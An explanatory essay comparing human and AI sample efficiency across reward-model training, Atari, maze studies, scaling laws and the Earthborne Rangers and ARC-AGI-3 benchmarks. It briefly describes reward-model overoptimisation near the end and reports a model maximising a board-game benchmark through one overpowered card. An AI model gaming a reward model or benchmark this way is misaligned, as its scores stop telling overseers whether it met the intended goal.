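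A rubric can be used to score every answer the policy writes to a prompt, whereas a comparison covers only two answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the policy wrote sixteen answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. If an expert needed 15 minutes to write each rubric, the full set would take about 5,000 hours and could be used to score about 320,000 answers in a single pass through the prompts. If comparing two answers took more than 15 minutes, even one comparison per prompt would require more expert time than writing the rubrics. The developer still has to pay for an AI judge to apply the rubrics and for experts to check a sample of its verdicts.

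## How learning from reward compares with human learning

People seem to need much less feedback than reward models to learn a goal that has to be judged rather than measured, though the size of the difference depends on what one counts. A trainee doctor whose supervisor comments on three cases a day receives fewer than 4,000 comments in five years. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

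*Sample efficiency* is how much a learner improves per unit of experience, but writers count three things as experience. *Lifetime data* is everything the learner has taken in. *Practice* is what an already educated learner needs to acquire one new skill, such as driving. *Trials* are the moves it takes to work out a single unfamiliar task, such as a puzzle with unstated rules. Many comparisons mix these up. A teenager may learn to drive in 20 hours, but this figure counts only practice and leaves out 16 years of seeing and moving. A network that starts from random weights also has to learn what those years taught the teenager, using only its training data.

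### Two hours of Atari

The best-known comparisons come from games, where researchers can count every action. Lake and colleagues made the Atari game Frostbite a standard example of a game that people learn far faster than deep networks do. The contrast is even larger in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a person can become competitive in well under a year. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong estimates that AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the game's Grandmaster level, learned from about 18 years of human games and 13,300 years of play against itself.

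Later agents needed much less play. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, about two hours of play per game. The agent learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action will lead to, and uses it to simulate moves before choosing one. It also revisits its old games with its latest model and learns from them again.

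On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the agent averaged 2.43 across 26 games, with a median of 1.29. The average is high partly because of a few very high scores, with Breakout and Demon Attack alone contributing about 40 per cent of the total. The agent scored below the human player in 11 games.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
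| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

In Frostbite, the agent's score was only a quarter of the way from random play to human play. According to the LessWrong post, it mostly wins reactive games that give frequent rewards and fails in games that require patience, a systematic search of a maze, or a long series of steps before any reward. A person who sees a key and a locked door in such a game plans to use the key on the door before receiving any reward.

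### Patel's argument about data

Unlike the Atari agents, current language models don't start from nothing, so the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks whether a gap with human learning remains after all their training. Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models have improved mainly because companies train them on more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much better at learning from each example.

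He first compares how much language people and models learn from. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. The most capable language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 100,000 to a million times as much.

Patel argues that a person must acquire most of their knowledge after birth rather than through evolution, because the genome is too small to hold it. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution may still have found a good learning rule or useful built-in rewards.

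Patel argues that a pre-trained model learns new skills more slowly than an educated person, even though the two should learn about equally fast if pre-training only made up for evolution. For each skill, companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write example answers and rubrics, whereas a programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

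This is Patel's most important premise because it compares models' practice with people's practice. It is also the least well measured, because his evidence is job advertisements and data companies' revenue. Companies may buy that much data partly because their models have to handle every customer's version of a task, while an employee handles one employer's. Models can also learn some things very quickly. The LessWrong post points out that a language model can often use a new notation after seeing one example in its prompt.

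### What unlimited size would save

Larger models learn more from the same data, so Patel also has to show that size can't close the gap. He uses the *Chinchilla* scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to the losses of language models of different sizes:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from too few weights, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from too little data.

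Training takes an amount of computing roughly proportional to $N \times D$. Suppose a developer keeps this product fixed, raises $N$ by 1 per cent and lowers $D$ by 1 per cent. The size term falls by about $\alpha$ per cent and the data term rises by about $\beta$ per cent. At the best division of computing between size and data, the two changes cancel:

$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}=\beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

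The size term is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and together they come to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. If $N$ now grows without limit, the size term disappears. A smaller dataset $D'$ gives the same loss as before when

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}}=\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'}=\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

With the original exponents, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$, this ratio is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. If both exponents were 0.35, it would be 7.2, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact values. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than these models, far more than a factor of 10 can explain.

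The derivation assumes that the developer split computing optimally between model size and data. But developers have a reason to train smaller models on more data, because smaller models cost less to run. If the size term were three times the data term, unlimited size would cut the data needed by a factor of $4^{1/0.28}$, or about 140, which is still much less than 100,000.

A more serious limitation is that the law describes only one family of networks learning to predict text, so it can't show how much data a different kind of learner would need. Patel similarly concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from current models.

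### Prior knowledge

The LessWrong post argues that most of the gap disappears on closer inspection, and attributes the gap to prior knowledge, learned world models and the size of the brain. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) provide its best evidence on prior knowledge in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. They then changed how things looked or worked, but kept the underlying structure and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

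| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background texture hides ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else, such as spikes that look like ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background texture, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
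| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all visual cues masked, players explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many players quit that the researchers had to raise the pay. The 20-minute average therefore probably understates how hard this version was.

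The researchers also had 40 people play a smaller game with its normal appearance and another 40 play it with the familiar cues removed. The first group needed about 3,000 key presses and the second about 6,500. A reinforcement learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million for either version, so even without the cues, people needed about 600 times fewer key presses than the agent. Players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow moves a character left, so the remaining gap is not a clean measure of how much better the human learning method is.

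The opposite test is to give a program prior knowledge. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a 2021 paper by Tsividis and colleagues, whose agent had built-in notions of objects, physics, other agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games with almost as little experience as people need. The agent didn't use deep learning, so the result shows how much prior knowledge can help, but not how a neural network could acquire it.

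Even animals with no education have useful prior knowledge. *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people in a virtual maze with mice from an earlier study of a real one. In an hour, people collected an average of 16.4 rewards and mice 18.6. A small neural network trained by reinforcement learning collected none until the researchers also gave it its position and direction. It then needed 100,000 steps to learn the best route, which is a lot of experience but took only one minute on a single graphics processor. Prior knowledge could also be a disadvantage. Some people collected rewards more slowly because they followed the walls, a trick they knew from other mazes.

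The post also objects to counting only words. A child's eyes send the brain about 10 million bits per second, which by age 12 adds up to roughly 15 times the information in a large text dataset. Both Patel and Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, reply that people born blind are just as intelligent in general. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain. If people can do without almost all of that data, it probably doesn't explain why they need so few words.

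### Imagined practice and brain size

World models let an agent practise without collecting new experience. The LessWrong post describes Dreamer 4, which learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised entirely inside the simulation and became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game using only recorded data. Reinforcement learning on language models normally doesn't use a world model this way, so according to the post, adding one should reduce the real experience these models need.

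Byrnes thinks comparisons with human learning should count imagined practice too. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, played 40 million games against itself. If all but 100 of those games had taken place inside a learned model, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important. A person who imagines a chess game has to spend time on it, and mostly isn't paying attention to the world meanwhile. Imagined practice helps a developer with plenty of computing and little data, but it is weaker evidence that the agent learns the way people do.

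Brain size explains only part of why people learn from less data than language models do. The post puts the human brain at about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which is about 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Treating each synapse as one weight is a rough guess. Under the Chinchilla law, a model 15 times larger than its compute-optimal size would need about a quarter of the data to reach the same loss.

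The argument from size is stronger for self-driving cars, because the network has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. That is more than a thousand times fewer weights than the brain has synapses, so the network may need far more driving data to make up for its small size.

Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's entire driving data is unfair. He claims instead that no existing general learning method could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The post's author replies that a network trained this way might be too large to run in a car. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a much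 larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

Nobody has tried this, so the disagreement is about a hypothetical system. The post's author also accepts that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but doubts that they will look very different from current methods. The replies weaken comparisons of lifetime data, and comparisons of people with untrained networks, more than they weaken Patel's point about practice. A model trained on trillions of tokens already has plenty of prior knowledge, so its need for hundreds of experts per skill still needs explaining.

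### Playing the same board game thirty times

The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether models improve with practice when nobody retrains them (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, July 2026). The models played *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. They received the rules and a list of cards, played 10 or 30 times, and could take notes between games. Epoch AI told them to do as well as possible in the last fifth of the games, which left the rest for experimenting.

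The models' scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced player achieved. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they played better from the start. The models also experimented little. There were 32 basic types of card deck, but each model used its most frequent choice in at least half of its practice games.

They also kept making the same tactical mistake. Careless play causes fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and a random player about 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. A written strategy guide raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though Epoch AI later found a larger effect with more specific, step-by-step advice.

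These results fit Patel's view, but the human baseline is weak because it comes from one player's recollections of a recent game. The models have also improved since then. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page, the best models have on average outscored the median human player since the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, and they occasionally match top players. In October, Epoch AI reported that Astra had scored perfectly in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans.

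High scores don't show that Astra improves with practice. It may have found the card by experimenting, or from the card list before its first game. Epoch AI has also reported fast progress on the computer card game *Slay the Spire*. A few months earlier, models could barely win. Models now win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest, but this too is progress from one model to the next. Scores that rise as a single model plays repeated games would be better evidence of learning from experience.

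### Counting moves on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures trials directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of small puzzle games that don't tell the player the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them could finish. The score for each level compares the player's number of actions, $a$, with a human number, $h$. In the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, the formula is

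$$S=\min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

The human number is the upper median among first-time players who completed the level, so if five people finished, it is the third-best result. An unfinished level scores zero. Because of the square, a player who needs twice as many actions as the human number gets 25 per cent of the credit, which *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes as a quadratic penalty on exploration. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. Completing only the first three levels at the human pace therefore earns 6/15, or 40 per cent, while using twice as many actions on them earns 10 per cent.

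Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience the model needs, not how much computing.

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra from September, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, on the same set of games but with different *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to a game. In the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

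The two best scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Adapter. The difference shows how much an agent's efficiency depends on keeping its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had found the same with an earlier model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in the official test and 38.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test, which kept the model's reasoning.

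The Standard score is the fair one for comparing models from different companies, but the Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since human players remember why they made their last move. In an Adapter run, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could solve the games.

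A current model can therefore learn in as few trials as people, or fewer, at least in small games with fixed rules. This supports the LessWrong author's claim that a learner with rich prior knowledge needs little new experience. It doesn't refute Patel, because the model may have gained that knowledge from an enormous amount of practice on similar puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 paper presents evidence of such practice for earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 matched the numbers in a puzzle to the correct colours, although its prompt didn't mention colours.

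The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in July. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. A model trained on thousands of similar games will need fewer trials in the next one because it has already had practice.

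Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a harder test, proposed by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues. A model should win each of the top 100 games in an app store, without training on them first and in about the time a person would need. They also claim that a language model almost always fails at a game it hasn't seen, which is no longer true for puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. But commercial games are much longer, and in some of them it isn't clear what winning means.

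### When no program can score the practice

Poor sample efficiency mainly means more computing when a program can score the results. If the results have to be judged instead, every extra attempt adds to the judging, and people can't judge hundreds of attempts at each task. The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives two conditions under which current reasoning models can automate a field: the model has enough knowledge of the field, and the field provides exact feedback on correctness. Goals that depend on judgment don't meet the second condition, even if the model knows the field well.

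A reward model can supply the missing scores, as a world model can. If an agent's world model of Breakout is wrong, playing the real game soon exposes the error, because the actual score differs from the predicted one. But errors in a reward model go uncorrected until somebody collects new human judgments. A learner that needs a lot of practice therefore has to rely heavily on the reward model, which creates a risk of overoptimisation.

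Patel argues that inefficient training can still pay, because a company trains a model once and uses it in billions of conversations. The argument applies to goals that rely on human judgment when many people share them. If $2 million worth of expert judgments improves 100 million conversations, the cost is two cents each. Spending the same amount to teach a model the house style of a 20-person office would come to $100,000 per employee. For standards that only a few people share, the model has to learn from a handful of examples, as a new employee would.

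Learning within the prompt might make this possible, and Astra's results show how quickly a model can now work out hidden rules. But an ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player when a level is complete, while an editor's standards stay hidden between corrections. A new employee can also ask the editor what a correction meant, and a comment can convey much more than a choice between two drafts.

Atari games, the mazes, *Earthborne Rangers* and ARC-AGI-3 are all scored automatically, so none of them shows whether people learn more efficiently than current models when success is a matter of judgment. To test this directly, researchers could give a novice writer and a model the same 50 comments from one editor. The editor would then judge new work from both without knowing which of them wrote it.
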